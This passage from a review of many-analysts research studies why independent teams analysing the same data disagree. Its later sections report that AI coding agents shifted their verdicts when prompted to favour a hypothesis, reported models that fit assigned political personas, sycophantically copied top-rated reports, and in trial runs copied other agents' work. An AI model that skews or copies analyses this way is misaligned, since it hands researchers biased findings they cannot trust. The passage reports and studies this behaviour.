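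Strong effects are far above the cut-off, which helps explain why some fMRI results survive almost any reasonable analysis. Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025), in *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, applied 24 typical analyses to scans of 1,080 people moving their hands, feet or tongue. All 24 gave the same overall pattern of activity in the motor cortex, with minor differences in its extent. When effects are near the cut-off, tiny changes to the data can alter which ones count as significant. Taylor and colleagues removed participants one at a time from their own analysis of the gambling data. Removing one person cut the number of significant clusters by a quarter at one point and raised it by 18% at another, while the full maps barely changed.

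Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues tested whether different cut-offs explained the teams' different verdicts by applying the same cut-off and the same definition of each region to all 64 maps. With a lenient cut-off, an average of 19% of teams would still have been outside the majority. But the choice of cut-off could change the majority answer. On hypothesis 2, 39% of the maps gave a yes under the lenient rule, compared with 77% under another common rule. An analyst who wants a particular verdict can therefore choose a cut-off that produces it, much as prompts steered the verdicts of the AI agents that analysed the football data.

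Applying the same cut-off to every team's map did not make their results agree, because the maps differed in strength. In many parts of the brain, the variation between teams was several times what Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues would expect between separate datasets. As Taylor and colleagues point out, the teams largely agreed on the pattern, but they did not agree closely on the numbers. We cannot tell from the maps whether teams disagreed about the size of an effect or about its standard error, because a z-statistic combines the two. Comparing the effects directly would be difficult, since software packages often report them in incompatible units.

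### Pooling the maps

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues also combined the teams' maps into one. The pooled map showed significant activity in the named region for hypotheses 2, 4, 5 and 6, although most teams had said no to 2, 4 and 6. It did not support hypothesis 1, which had received more yes answers than any of those three. A majority vote would therefore have been a poor guide to what the pooled map showed.

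As with the pooled analyses of technology use, the calculation has to allow for the fact that everyone analysed the same people. Lefort-Besnard, Nichols and Maumet (2025), in *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, adapted a standard method for this purpose. If every pair of K maps has the same correlation ρ, their formula becomes

pooled z = average z / √[(1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K]

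Suppose 64 teams all find a z-statistic of 1.0, which is weak evidence. If their maps were independent (ρ = 0), the pooled value would be 8, which is overwhelming evidence. At ρ = 0.5, it would be only 1.4. Even that is higher than any single team's result, although no one has scanned a new participant. Lefort-Besnard and colleagues therefore also developed versions of the pooling method that keep the pooled map on the scale of a typical team's. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues see their pooled result as evidence that fMRI can give reliable answers. The result shows that the teams' maps contained a common signal, but testing whether that signal holds beyond this sample would require new participants.

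### Near-infrared light: data quality and experience

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) measures brain activity by shining light through the scalp to detect changes in the blood. It is cheaper and more portable than fMRI. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, Yücel, Luke and colleagues (2025) gave 38 teams two datasets and let them choose their own methods. In the first dataset, participants heard speech, noise or silence, and teams tested seven hypotheses about the whole group. In the second, ten people tapped their fingers, and teams tested four hypotheses on each person separately. Again, no two teams used the same analysis.

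In the near-infrared study, at least 80% of teams agreed on five of the seven group-level hypotheses. Yücel and colleagues summarise this as agreement among nearly 80% of teams and find it encouraging. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues wrote of "high levels of disagreement" in the fMRI study, where an average of 80% of teams sided with the majority. The near-infrared teams arguably had the easier task, because earlier research had already clearly answered three of their seven questions. One of those three was whether speech activates the left auditory cortex more than noise does, yet only 58% of the teams found that it does.

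Teams agreed less on individual participants, and how much they agreed depended on the quality of the data. The first three tapping hypotheses predicted activity in the motor cortex on the opposite side from the moving hand. For the six participants with the clearest signals, between 52% and 59% of teams gave the expected answer, compared with 31% to 47% for the other four. Teams can also agree with one another without agreeing with earlier research. On the fourth hypothesis, that longer tapping produces a larger response, only 22% of teams gave the expected answer, yet more than 60% agreed with one another on every participant.

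The evidence about methods is weaker. Averaging the signal over repeated trials instead of fitting a statistical model was associated with nine of the 47 outcomes, and testing single measurement channels instead of regions was also associated with nine. None of these associations remained significant after Yücel and colleagues corrected for the number of tests.

Teams that were more confident in their skills agreed more on the group-level hypotheses. Their answers had an average similarity of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.50 for less confident teams. They were also more likely to find the expected response to speech in the left auditory cortex (90% against 60%). Confidence rose modestly with years of experience, so Yücel and colleagues suggest that experienced researchers make fewer errors or settle on similar methods. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks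 because their test treats each pair of teams as a separate observation, even though every team belongs to many pairs. Confident teams agreed no more than the rest on the individual-level hypotheses.

Yücel and colleagues caution that teams can agree and still be wrong, and they propose testing methods on synthetic data with a known answer. They compared only the teams' verdicts, so their comparison does not show how much the estimates differed.

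## Seventy-three teams test whether immigration weakens support for social policy

The organisers of the football and brain-scan studies could explain only part of the disagreement between their teams. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, tried to explain more by recording 73 teams' choices in detail and checking which choices predicted the results. The recorded choices accounted for less than 5% of the variation in the estimates, and the researchers attributed the rest to a "hidden universe" of small decisions by individual researchers. Critics replied that nearly all the estimates were close to zero, so there was little variation to explain.

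### One hypothesis and 1,253 models

The teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits. The economists Alberto Alesina and Edward Glaeser had used this idea to explain why social security differs between North America and Europe. The teams' 161 researchers were mostly sociologists and political scientists, and 83% had taught data analysis.

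The data came from the International Social Survey Programme, which asked people in 31 countries whether the government should be responsible for six things, including jobs, health care and housing. The survey ran in up to five waves between 1985 and 2016. For each country, the organisers added immigrants' share of the population (the "stock") and the net change in the stock (the "flow").

Each team began by reproducing a 2014 study by David Brady and Ryan Finnigan, who had mostly found no effect. Teams that had the original code had almost no analytic freedom in this step. *The reliability of replications* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2025) reports that these teams matched the sign and significance of 95.7% of the original results.

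The teams then designed their own tests and submitted a plan before running them. They could analyse the six survey questions separately or combine them, use either measure of immigration, and choose among the countries and years. The organisers promised everyone co-authorship regardless of their results, so nobody needed a striking one. In the end, 71 teams produced estimates from 1,253 models. The average team ran 17.5 models, and one ran 124.

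Each team also judged whether its results supported or rejected the hypothesis, or whether the data could not test it. Sixteen teams gave separate verdicts for stock and flow, so there were 89 verdicts. The hypothesis was rejected in 54, supported in 23 (26%, which the paper misprints as 28.5%) and judged untestable in 12. Teams generally used "reject" even when their results were merely inconclusive.

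### What "unexplained" means

Breznau and colleagues recorded 166 features of the models and teams, such as the type of regression, the choice of countries and the analysts' expertise. They set aside 59 that applied to only one or two teams and searched the other 107 for the best predictors of the estimates. Modelling choices explained 2.6% of the total variance and researchers' characteristics at most 1.2%, while 95.2% remained unexplained.

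The unexplained part is the variation in estimates that the organisers' statistical model could not predict from the features they had recorded. It isn't necessarily random. Running the same code on the same data normally gives the same number, so every difference between estimates must come from some difference in the analysis.

One reason may be that the effect of one choice depends on another. Suppose analysts choose between stock and flow, and between all countries and rich countries only. The estimate is 0.02 if they pair stock with all countries or flow with rich countries, and −0.02 for the other two pairings. If analysts use all four pairings equally often, the average estimate is zero for every option, so neither choice explains any of the variance on its own, although the two together explain all of it.

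Breznau and colleagues tested pairs of choices but not larger combinations. They had only 87 team-level cases and could include at most seven pairs at a time. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) cites a later simulation by Saltelli and colleagues in which single choices explained little of the variation and combinations explained much of it.

A simulation in the 2022 paper suggests that this is right. As a benchmark, Breznau and colleagues simulated 2,304 models by varying 23 choices, and those choices explained only about 16% of the variance in the simulated estimates. The simulation included no unrecorded decisions by researchers, so most of the remaining 84% presumably came from the way the choices combined. A low explained share is therefore only weak evidence that the researchers' important decisions went unrecorded.

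The 95.2% also refers mainly to differences within teams. In a later reply to a critic, two of the organisers put the variance between teams at 11.2% of the total. The rest was variation among each team's own models. Of the variance between teams, 82.4% was unexplained.

### Wildly different or consistently near zero?

The unexplained share of the variation also doesn't show how large the variation was. Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023) pointed out in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes* that 90% of the estimates lay between −0.037 and 0.037. Breznau and colleagues had standardised both variables, so an estimate of 0.037 means that support rises by 0.037 standard deviations when immigration rises by one standard deviation. That would move an average person from the 50th percentile of support to between the 51st and 52nd. By a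 common convention, the threshold for a "small" effect is about 0.2.

The same models look very different when the yardstick is statistical significance.

| Yardstick | Result |
|---|---|
| Significance of the estimates | 25% negative, 17% positive, 58% not significant |
| Teams' verdicts | 61% reject, 26% support, 13% not testable |
| Size of the estimates | 90% within ±0.037 standard deviations |
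| Size after Mathur and colleagues removed sampling error | 90% within ±0.014 standard deviations |

Both descriptions can be true because the survey had tens of thousands of respondents, which makes standard errors so small that even trivial effects can be statistically significant. Suppose three teams get estimates of −0.015, 0 and 0.015, each with a standard error of 0.005. Based on significance tests, the first team finds that immigration reduces support, the second finds no effect, and the third finds that it increases support, even though all three estimates are practically zero.

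Mathur and colleagues also suggest that much of the unexplained variation may be ordinary sampling error, which confidence intervals already cover. If their ranges reflect roughly normal distributions, real differences would make up only about 14% of the variance, since (0.014/0.037)² is 0.14. That share is probably too low, because an ordinary meta-analysis subtracts too much sampling error when teams share one dataset, as these did. The true spread probably lies between the two ranges and is small even at the upper end.

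In *Reply to Mathur et al*, Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke (2023) conceded that they should have paid more attention to effect sizes, and added that the teams had also relied on statistical significance. Teams with a larger number of significant negative estimates were more likely to support the hypothesis (a correlation of 0.55). A published paper usually emphasizes its conclusion, so two people who each read only one team's conclusion could easily have come away with opposite impressions.

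Mathur and colleagues are right about the estimates. Most of the models produced nearly the same estimate of how much immigration changes attitudes, and it was very small. The teams disagreed widely about what to conclude from such small numbers, much as the brain-scan teams reached opposite conclusions from similar maps.

### Did the teams test one hypothesis?

In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (Engzell, 2023), Per Engzell, a sociologist at University College London, argued that the teams had addressed several questions. Support for public housing and support for pensions are different outcomes, he noted, and comparing countries answers a different question from following one country over time. He thought it would have been remarkable if the results had not varied.

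Engzell also thought the project might count as a successful replication, because most estimates fell in a narrow range around zero and Brady and Finnigan had mostly found no effect. Their paper contained 174 estimates, some negative and some positive. Readers of a single study can therefore often see this kind of variation, which weakens the claim that it is hidden. He also objected to the data, which are observational and measure attitudes imperfectly. Better data might have brought the teams' results closer together.

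Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that broad variation remained after they adjusted for the measures each team used. That is a fair reply to the simplest version of the objection, in which one survey question gives consistently higher estimates than another. It is less effective if a measure's effect depends on a team's other choices. Breznau and Rinke also consider 11.2% of the variance a substantial share for differences between teams, and they say nobody yet knows how much a more precise estimand would reduce the spread.

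Holzmeister and colleagues left the project out of their review of disagreement between analysts because each team ran many models and they could not tell which estimate to use. Without one main estimate per team, the spread of the project's results is not directly comparable with the nonstandard errors from other studies.

Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl, the Munich sociologists who reanalysed the football study, made a broader criticism in *Toward a more credible assessment of the credibility of science* (2024). They argue that organisers of many-analysts studies should identify where the variation comes from, give analysts incentives like those in ordinary research, and combine the results with a proper meta-analysis. In their view, some recent studies failed to do this and made science look less credible than it is. The criticism about incentives applies to the immigration project. Guaranteed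 co-authorship removed the temptation to exaggerate, but a team that shares credit with more than 150 other researchers also has less to lose from a careless model.

### Did the analysts' politics matter?

Before they saw the data, the researchers rated on a scale from 0 to 6 whether immigration laws in their country should be tougher or more relaxed. In 2022, Breznau and colleagues found no significant link between these ratings and the teams' results. Breznau later reanalysed the data with the Harvard economist George Borjas and reached the opposite conclusion.

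Borjas and Breznau classed 31 teams as pro-immigration because more than half of their members had answered 5 or 6. They classed nine teams as anti-immigration because at least one member had answered 1 or 2, and they classed the remaining 31 as moderate. The average estimate was 0.014 for pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams, a gap of 0.033. Adjusting for team size, experience and academic discipline increased the gap to 0.085, with a standard error of 0.031.

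These numbers are on a different scale from those of Mathur and colleagues. Borjas and Breznau interpret them as changes in the probability that someone supports a government programme when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The gap is hard to take literally, because at that rate a rise of five percentage points in that share would put the two groups' predictions more than 40 points apart.

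They think the 2022 analysis missed the effect because it held the teams' modelling choices constant. If analysts' views influence their results through the models they choose, comparing only analysts with similar models removes the very effect in question. They identify five choices that seem to matter most in combination:

- whether to merge the survey questions into one score
- whether to measure immigration as a stock or a flow
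- whether to use a multilevel model that groups respondents by country and year
- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the 2016 survey

To estimate how much of the gap came from these choices, Borjas and Breznau gave each combination an "expected" result, the average of all the estimates that used it. The gap in expected results was 0.058, or 68% of the full 0.085. But only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest expected results, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest. For those combinations, the expected result is the average of one side's estimates, so the calculation can't fully separate the effect of the choices from other differences between the teams.

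Other participants had also rated each team's design without seeing its results or knowing who had proposed it. Moderate teams received the highest average score, 0.35, compared with 0.03 for anti-immigration and −0.33 for pro-immigration teams. Borjas and Breznau caution that the raters may have preferred conventional methods, which are not always the most accurate.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced these numbers but argue that the gap depends on a coding error. The discipline categories were so narrow that four teams were each the only team in their category. A regression that adjusts separately for each category fits such a team exactly, whatever its views on immigration, so the team has no influence on the estimated effect of ideology. The four teams had contributed 80 estimates that contradicted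 the hypothesis. Once Auspurg and Brüderl changed the coding to include them, the effect was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared when they used the outcome measure and weights from the 2022 paper.

*No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* (2026), a commentary on the dispute, quotes more of their analysis. The link between ideology and results was close to zero without the controls for discipline, and they think Borjas and Breznau never properly justified why adding those controls should reveal it. The effect was significant in only three of the 84 versions of the analysis they ran, and those three versions were all close to the original.

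Breznau and Borjas (2026) respond in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that the critics have presented no new evidence that warrants a correction. They also note that Auspurg and Brüderl have checked more than ten published studies and found every one fragile, and they take this as a sign of bias. Even if Auspurg and Brüderl were biased, that would not settle how to code the disciplines of four teams.

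Borjas and Breznau had run their own multiverse of 883 models and found an effect in 88% of them at a lenient 10% significance threshold. Two pairs of researchers therefore reached opposite conclusions from the same data, because each multiverse contained only the versions of the analysis that its authors considered reasonable. The evidence for an effect of ideology here is weak, since it depends heavily on a few teams and on the controls for discipline. But with only nine anti-immigration teams, a nonsignificant result can't rule out a moderate effect.

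### AI agents with assigned beliefs

Experimenters can randomly assign political views to AI agents, but not to human researchers. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave the immigration task to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They ran each agent 20 times with a neutral prompt, 20 times with a prompt saying that the agent believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy, and 20 times with an instruction to "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis".

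| Prompt | Claude Code runs that supported the hypothesis | Codex runs that supported the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Stated belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Search for support | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The stated belief had little effect on either agent. The average estimate barely changed, from −0.008 to −0.007, and the small rise in supportive verdicts could easily be chance. The instruction to search for support greatly changed Claude Code's verdicts, but not its estimates. The share of estimates that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, but chance could also explain that difference.

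Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in verdicts mainly to missing decision rules. With the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans included a rule for what would count as support, such as at least four of six estimates being negative and significant. With the search prompt, only eight did. Missing rules can't be the whole explanation, because even if all 12 runs without a rule had supported the hypothesis, at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have done so too. Some of those rules were weak, and one run treated a p-value of 0.10 as sufficient. A rule written in advance helps only if it is strict and the analyst follows it.

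The study also tested whether AI agents would make research more uniform. Claude Code ran about 53 statistical models per attempt, roughly three times as many as Codex or a typical human team. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the agents were at least as methodologically diverse as people, but for Codex this depends on the measure. They calculated the overlap between two models as the number of choices they shared divided by the number found in either. The median overlap was 0.70 among Codex's models and about 0.45 among those of Claude Code and the human teams. Both agents included Eastern European countries less often than people did. The agents could search the web, so some may have read about the original project before choosing their methods.

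Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found a much larger effect of stated beliefs. They gave 20 Claude Code agents a short paragraph describing a pro-immigration persona and 20 an anti-immigration one, and told them all to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, with access to the earlier results, and then chose one of the 100 models to report. The average gap between the two sides was 0.020, which is 72% of the 0.028 gap they estimated among 42 human teams with a stated position on immigration.

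The two personas gave nearly identical results in the first round, but their results diverged as each agent decided what to try next. When two agents found a similar negative association, the anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence for its view. The pro-immigration agent added controls because it suspected that other differences between countries had caused the association. The gap widened further when the agents chose which model to report. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no real relationship with attitudes, a gap of 0.008 remained.

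That final choice may be one reason the two studies disagree about stated beliefs. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the models in a run, which hides any tendency to report the one that best fits the stated belief. They also compared a belief with a neutral prompt, while Miao and colleagues compared two opposing beliefs. The studies used different versions of Claude as well.

The 72% figure is less secure than the gap between the agents because it uses the human gap as its benchmark, and Auspurg and Brüderl dispute that the human gap reflects ideology at all. The agents' gap doesn't depend on that dispute, because the experimenters assigned the beliefs and kept everything else the same. The gap between the two sides' z-statistics, which measure statistical significance, was 5.7 among the agents and 0.6 among the human teams.

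Reviewers would probably not have caught the problem from the reports alone. Miao and colleagues ran the same experiment on three other questions, including whether coffee is good for health, and an AI reviewer found no major errors in 86% of all the reports. Human experts reviewed a sample of 40 reports, and 78% of these received a pass from most of their reviewers. The experts agreed only weakly with one another, so a pass doesn't guarantee that an analysis was sound. But the AI reviewer passed both sides at similar rates, which suggests that obvious mistakes did not cause the gap. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so a researcher could cheaply run dozens and publish the one with the most convenient result.

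Miao and colleagues propose the "m-value" as a safeguard. It is the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one, and they estimate it by having AI agents run many analyses. In the immigration project, 13.5% of the human analyses had an m-value below 0.05. About 5% would be expected if people and agents drew from the same range of methods, but they may not. Alizadeh and colleagues found that no model specified by an agent exactly matched any of the 342 human models in their sample, so a human result could look extreme only because agents rarely choose the method behind it.

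## Finance and economics: how feedback and fixed instructions change the spread

The organisers of a many-analysts study can try to reduce disagreement between teams by showing them one another's work or by giving them tighter instructions. In a large finance study, feedback roughly halved the typical spread of estimates. In a large economics study, fixing the research design did not bring the estimates closer together, but supplying ready-cleaned data probably helped a little.

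### Six trends in a futures market

Menkveld and colleagues gave their 164 teams 720 million trade records for EuroStoxx 50 futures, contracts that let investors bet on the share prices of large companies in the euro area. The records covered 2002 to 2018 and showed whether each party was trading for itself or for a client. Each team chose its own measures of six features of the market and estimated the average yearly percentage change in each.

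Some questions left analysts far more freedom than others. Calculating clients' share of trading volume is close to counting, but market efficiency, meaning here how closely prices follow a random walk, can be measured in many ways.

The table compares the nonstandard error with the median standard error the teams reported. It also shows that median multiplied by 1.35, which puts it on the same scale as an interquartile range. All figures are in percentage points a year.

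| Trend | Nonstandard error before feedback | Median standard error | Standard error × 1.35 | Nonstandard error after all feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 6.7 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Realised bid-ask spread | 7.5 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Clients' share of volume | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Realised spread paid by clients | 5.9 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| Share of client trades made by market order | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
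| Clients' trading revenue | 21.4 | 9.7 | 13.1 | 1.1 |

For market efficiency, the choice of team initially added about twice as much uncertainty as chance did. The two were about equal for both measures of the realised spread, which is roughly the profit earned by traders who post prices for others to accept. If two sources of uncertainty are independent and equally large, the total uncertainty is about 1.4 times the standard error.

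The nonstandard error was 1.2 points even on clients' share of volume, where the median estimate was a fall of 3.3% a year. Menkveld and colleagues included this question partly to check whether vague wording could explain the whole spread. They conclude that it could not, although the teams tended to agree more on the more precise questions.

To find out which choices mattered, the organisers asked each team what it had done at the main decision points and reran simplified versions of the analyses. The choice of statistical model and of the time interval between measurements strongly affected the results for several questions. About 60% of the teams had averaged the percentage changes from one period to the next, which can badly distort a trend in noisy data. If a measure falls from 100 to 50 and then returns to 100, the two changes are −50% and +100%, which average +25% even though the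 measure ended where it started.

When the organisers applied this method to market efficiency, the median yearly trend was −4.56% with yearly data, −200% with monthly data and −23,000% with daily data. Fitting a straight line to the measurements avoided the problem. Some of the spread came from a method that works badly with daily data, so counting all of it as disagreement between equally good analyses would overstate that disagreement.

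Other choices changed the estimand. When analysts compared price movements over seconds with movements over minutes, almost every version showed that efficiency had declined. When they compared days with months, about half showed that it had increased. Both results could be correct, because a market can become less efficient over seconds and more efficient over months.

The most influential choice for clients' trading revenue was whether to count a negative number becoming more negative as a negative change, as 79% of teams did, or a positive one, as 21% did. Many teams may not have noticed they were making this choice.

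### Comments, model papers and a final estimate

After working alone, each team received written comments from two of 34 outside evaluators and could revise its analysis. The organisers then showed every team anonymised versions of the five papers the evaluators had rated highest, and allowed another revision. Finally, each team could report whatever estimate it now believed, even without code to produce it, so a team could adopt a number from one of the five papers.

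The reductions below are averages across the six questions, as a share of the original spread.

| Step | Fall in the nonstandard error | Fall in the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Comments from two evaluators | 13% | 41% |
| Five top-rated papers | 24% | 22% |
| Final estimate, no code required | 10% | 6% |
| All steps | 47% | 68% |

The total reduction is statistically significant, but the effect of each step on the nonstandard error is too uncertain to say which mattered most. Written comments appear to have mainly removed extreme results. Every team went through every step, so the study has no comparison group, and some teams might have found their own mistakes just by having more time.

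The change in disagreement after feedback also differed widely between questions. The nonstandard error for clients' trading revenue fell from 21.4 to 1.1, but for clients' share of volume, the most precise question, it rose from 1.2 to 1.7.

Feedback sometimes changed the typical estimate as well as how much the teams disagreed. For the realised bid-ask spread, the median estimate moved from about zero in the early papers to −2.3% a year in the later ones, which adds up to a fall of about a third over the whole period. Nobody knows the true trend, so the study cannot show whether the later estimate was more accurate.

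### Quality and expectations

Menkveld and colleagues combined publications, expertise, experience with large datasets, seniority and team size into one score for team quality. When this score was one standard deviation higher, the nonstandard error was 2.8% larger, a tiny but statistically significant difference, while the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of results was 11.9% smaller. Higher-scoring teams were thus less likely to report extreme results, but their more typical results were no closer together.

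Among the parts of the score, having a senior academic on the team was associated with a 19.4% smaller nonstandard error per standard deviation, but having published in a leading journal was associated with a 26.4% larger one.

The quality of the work itself was a better predictor. An independent agency, Cascad, tested whether each team's code reproduced its reported results. A reproducibility score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 25.0% smaller nonstandard error, and an evaluator rating one standard deviation higher with a 33.3% smaller one. However, each evaluator read nine or ten papers and could compare their results, so an unusual result may have lowered a paper's rating.

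A 2021 version of the paper found that most of the links with quality were not significant. That version used a method sensitive to extreme outliers, which the organisers replaced after comments from the journal's referees. Readers of the two versions could therefore draw different conclusions about quality from the same 164 teams.

The teams underestimated how much they would disagree. Each predicted the standard deviation of all the teams' estimates, with a chance to win $300 for a prediction within 50% of the true value. On average the predictions were 71.7% too low, partly because a few absurd estimates had inflated the true values. But even after the organisers removed the top and bottom 2.5% of estimates, at least three quarters of the teams had predicted too little spread on five of the six questions. They came closest on clients' share of volume, where the average prediction was only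 9.0% too low.

### One immigration policy, three sets of instructions

In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025) had 146 teams do the same task three times. The teams used a large government survey to estimate how eligibility for Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) changed the probability of working full-time, defined as usually working at least 35 hours a week. DACA is a US programme that has given work permits since 2012 to some undocumented immigrants who came to the country as children. The teams focused on people born in Mexico, who made up most of those eligible.

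In the first round, teams chose whom to study and whom to compare them with. In the second, the organisers fixed the research design. Teams had to compare eligible people aged 26 to 30 when the programme began with people aged 31 to 35 who would have qualified but for their age. If full-time work rose by six percentage points in the younger group and two in the older group, the estimated effect would be four points. In the third round, the organisers kept this design and supplied cleaned data, with the sample already selected and the variables coded.

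| Result | Free choice | Fixed design | Fixed design and cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interquartile range of estimates, weighted by precision (points) | 3.1 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Interquartile range of estimates, unweighted (points) | 3.7 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Standard deviation of estimates, unweighted (points) | 9.5 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Median estimate, unweighted (points) | 3.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Median standard error (points) | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
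| Interquartile range of sample sizes (people) | 295,187 | 29,144 | about 0 |

Fixing the design reduced the spread of sample sizes by 90%, but the spread of estimates grew slightly. The estimates were closest together in the third round, when teams used identical cleaned data, which suggests that data cleaning mattered more than research design. The evidence is limited, because Huntington-Klein and Portner found no statistically significant change in the variance of the estimates between any rounds. The standard deviation barely changed because a few extreme results remained. Even in the third round, one team reported that eligibility reduced full-time work by 81 points, while another reported a 65-point increase. Every team also did the rounds in the same order, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

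The fixed design failed to bring estimates together largely because many teams did not follow it. The organisers read the teams' code and found that only 47 of 145 defined the eligible group exactly as instructed (the paper's text gives 20–25%, but its table adds up to 32%). Some departures were small, such as including people who arrived at age 16 when the rule required arrival before 16. Other teams left out a whole condition, such as not being a US citizen. A few selected non-veterans instead of veterans, probably because they misread a survey code.

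The second-round estimates formed two clusters, one near the typical first-round result and the other near what most teams would find in the third round. Teams that had followed the definition exactly were more likely to be in the cluster near the third-round result. Organisations that agree on a common protocol for testing an AI model could also fail to follow it exactly. Comparing their final scores would not reveal this, so someone has to check what each team did.

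Tighter instructions also changed the question. The organisers asked teams about everyone eligible in the first round, but about people aged 26 to 30 in the later rounds. They had also accidentally left an education requirement out of the first set of instructions. The median estimate rose from 3.0 to 5.0 points, a shift almost as large as the final interquartile range. Teams agreed more closely in the third round, but they were answering a narrower question, so their agreement does not show that the first-round answers were wrong.

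Teams' estimates were only weakly correlated from one round to the next (0.20 between the first and second rounds, 0.08 between the second and third), so teams evidently had no stable tendency to report high or low effects. Occupation, experience and demographic characteristics did not reliably predict the estimates either.

### Why peer review seemed to work in one study only

Huntington-Klein and Portner also tested feedback, and unlike the finance study, their study had a comparison group. After each round, they randomly assigned two thirds of the researchers to review one another's work in pairs. The rest neither gave nor received a review. Peer review had no consistent effect on the spread.

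It is unclear whether peer review reduced disagreement. Pairs of researchers who reviewed each other after the first round went from 8.8 points apart on average to 5.9 in the next round, while pairs without a review went from 4.0 to 6.3. But the reviewed pairs had started much further apart, presumably by chance, and the average gap was nearly the same in both groups by the second round. After that round, the unreviewed pairs moved closer together than the reviewed pairs did.

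These results do not contradict the finance study, because the economists received much weaker feedback. Each economist saw the work of only one other participant, who might have made the same mistakes, and fewer than 30 revised their work after any round. The finance teams received comments from two outside evaluators and then saw five papers that those evaluators considered the best. But the finance study had no comparison group, and the economics study, which had one, tested only weak feedback, so neither shows how much strong feedback would reduce the spread compared with giving teams a second chance without it.

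### AI agents copy the top-rated reports

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, repeated the finance design with 150 AI agents running in Claude Code, 100 on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on its Opus 4.6. Each agent tested six hypotheses about the market for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of US shares, using about 7 billion records of trades and price quotes from 2015 to 2024. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours, whereas the human study took roughly 27 years of researchers' time. In trial runs, some agents found and copied other agents' work, so Gao and Xiao ran the experiment in isolated environments.

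In the first stage, when the agents worked independently, how much they disagreed depended heavily on the question. The interquartile range was 0.43 percentage points a year for the quoted bid-ask spread and 10.69 for trading volume. Whether agents measured volume in dollars or in shares explained 95% of the variance in their volume estimates. Those using dollars typically found a rise of 6.1% a year, while those using shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both can be true if fewer shares change hands at higher prices. Among agents that made the same choice, the interquartile range was no more than 0.25.

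In the second stage, each agent received a written review from an AI. The interquartile range barely changed for any hypothesis, although 42% of the agents switched measures. Across all six hypotheses, 28% moved towards the median and 36% moved away from it.

The third stage, in which the agents saw the five top-rated reports, had a much larger effect. Within groups of agents that converged on one type of measure, the interquartile range fell by 80–99%. The spread across all 150 agents fell for some hypotheses and rose for others, because different groups still used different measures.

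The way agents switched measures suggests they were copying. On market efficiency, 71% of those that had used autocorrelation, a standard measure, changed to the variance ratio used in the top reports. On volume, 87% of agents that had measured dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. If the reports had contained a good argument for one measure, most of the switching should have gone in one direction. Gao and Xiao think the likely cause is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with what they are shown. They tested only one round of review with simple prompts, and a better-designed system might do more than copy.

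The agents also used fewer methods than the human teams. All 150 fitted a trend line by ordinary regression, and none averaged percentage changes, which most of the human teams had done. The instructions may have encouraged the agents' choice by asking for an average yearly change and a test against no change. Not averaging percentage changes may have been an improvement, since that method had produced a trend of −23,000% a year in the human study's data.

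A narrow range of methods is more worrying when it comes from a particular model's habits. On market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation and every Opus agent used the variance ratio, so the spread depended partly on how many copies of each model the researchers ran. Gao and Xiao also gave the first-stage task to 35 agents running on OpenAI's Codex models. Thirty-four of them measured volume in shares, and the interquartile range was 1.7 points, compared with 10.7 for the Claude agents. Someone who used only the Codex agents would have seen little sign that the direction of the trend depends on the definition of volume.

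### Accuracy or imitation?

A smaller spread does not necessarily mean better answers. Suppose five teams estimate an effect as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the true value is 3. Their average error is 1.2. If they all adopt the estimate of 5, the spread disappears and the average error rises to 2.

In the finance study, the teams' first revisions are the least likely to be imitation, because the teams had not yet seen one another's papers. Most of the reduction in extreme results came at this point, which fits with evaluators catching mistakes. But each evaluator had read several papers and could have nudged teams towards a common approach. In the later steps, teams could copy one another openly. That can be sensible if a team recognises a better method, but the resulting estimates are no longer independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Menkveld and colleagues add that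 published estimates will probably also be closer together if researchers keep trying analyses until one is statistically significant, but those estimates may be biased.

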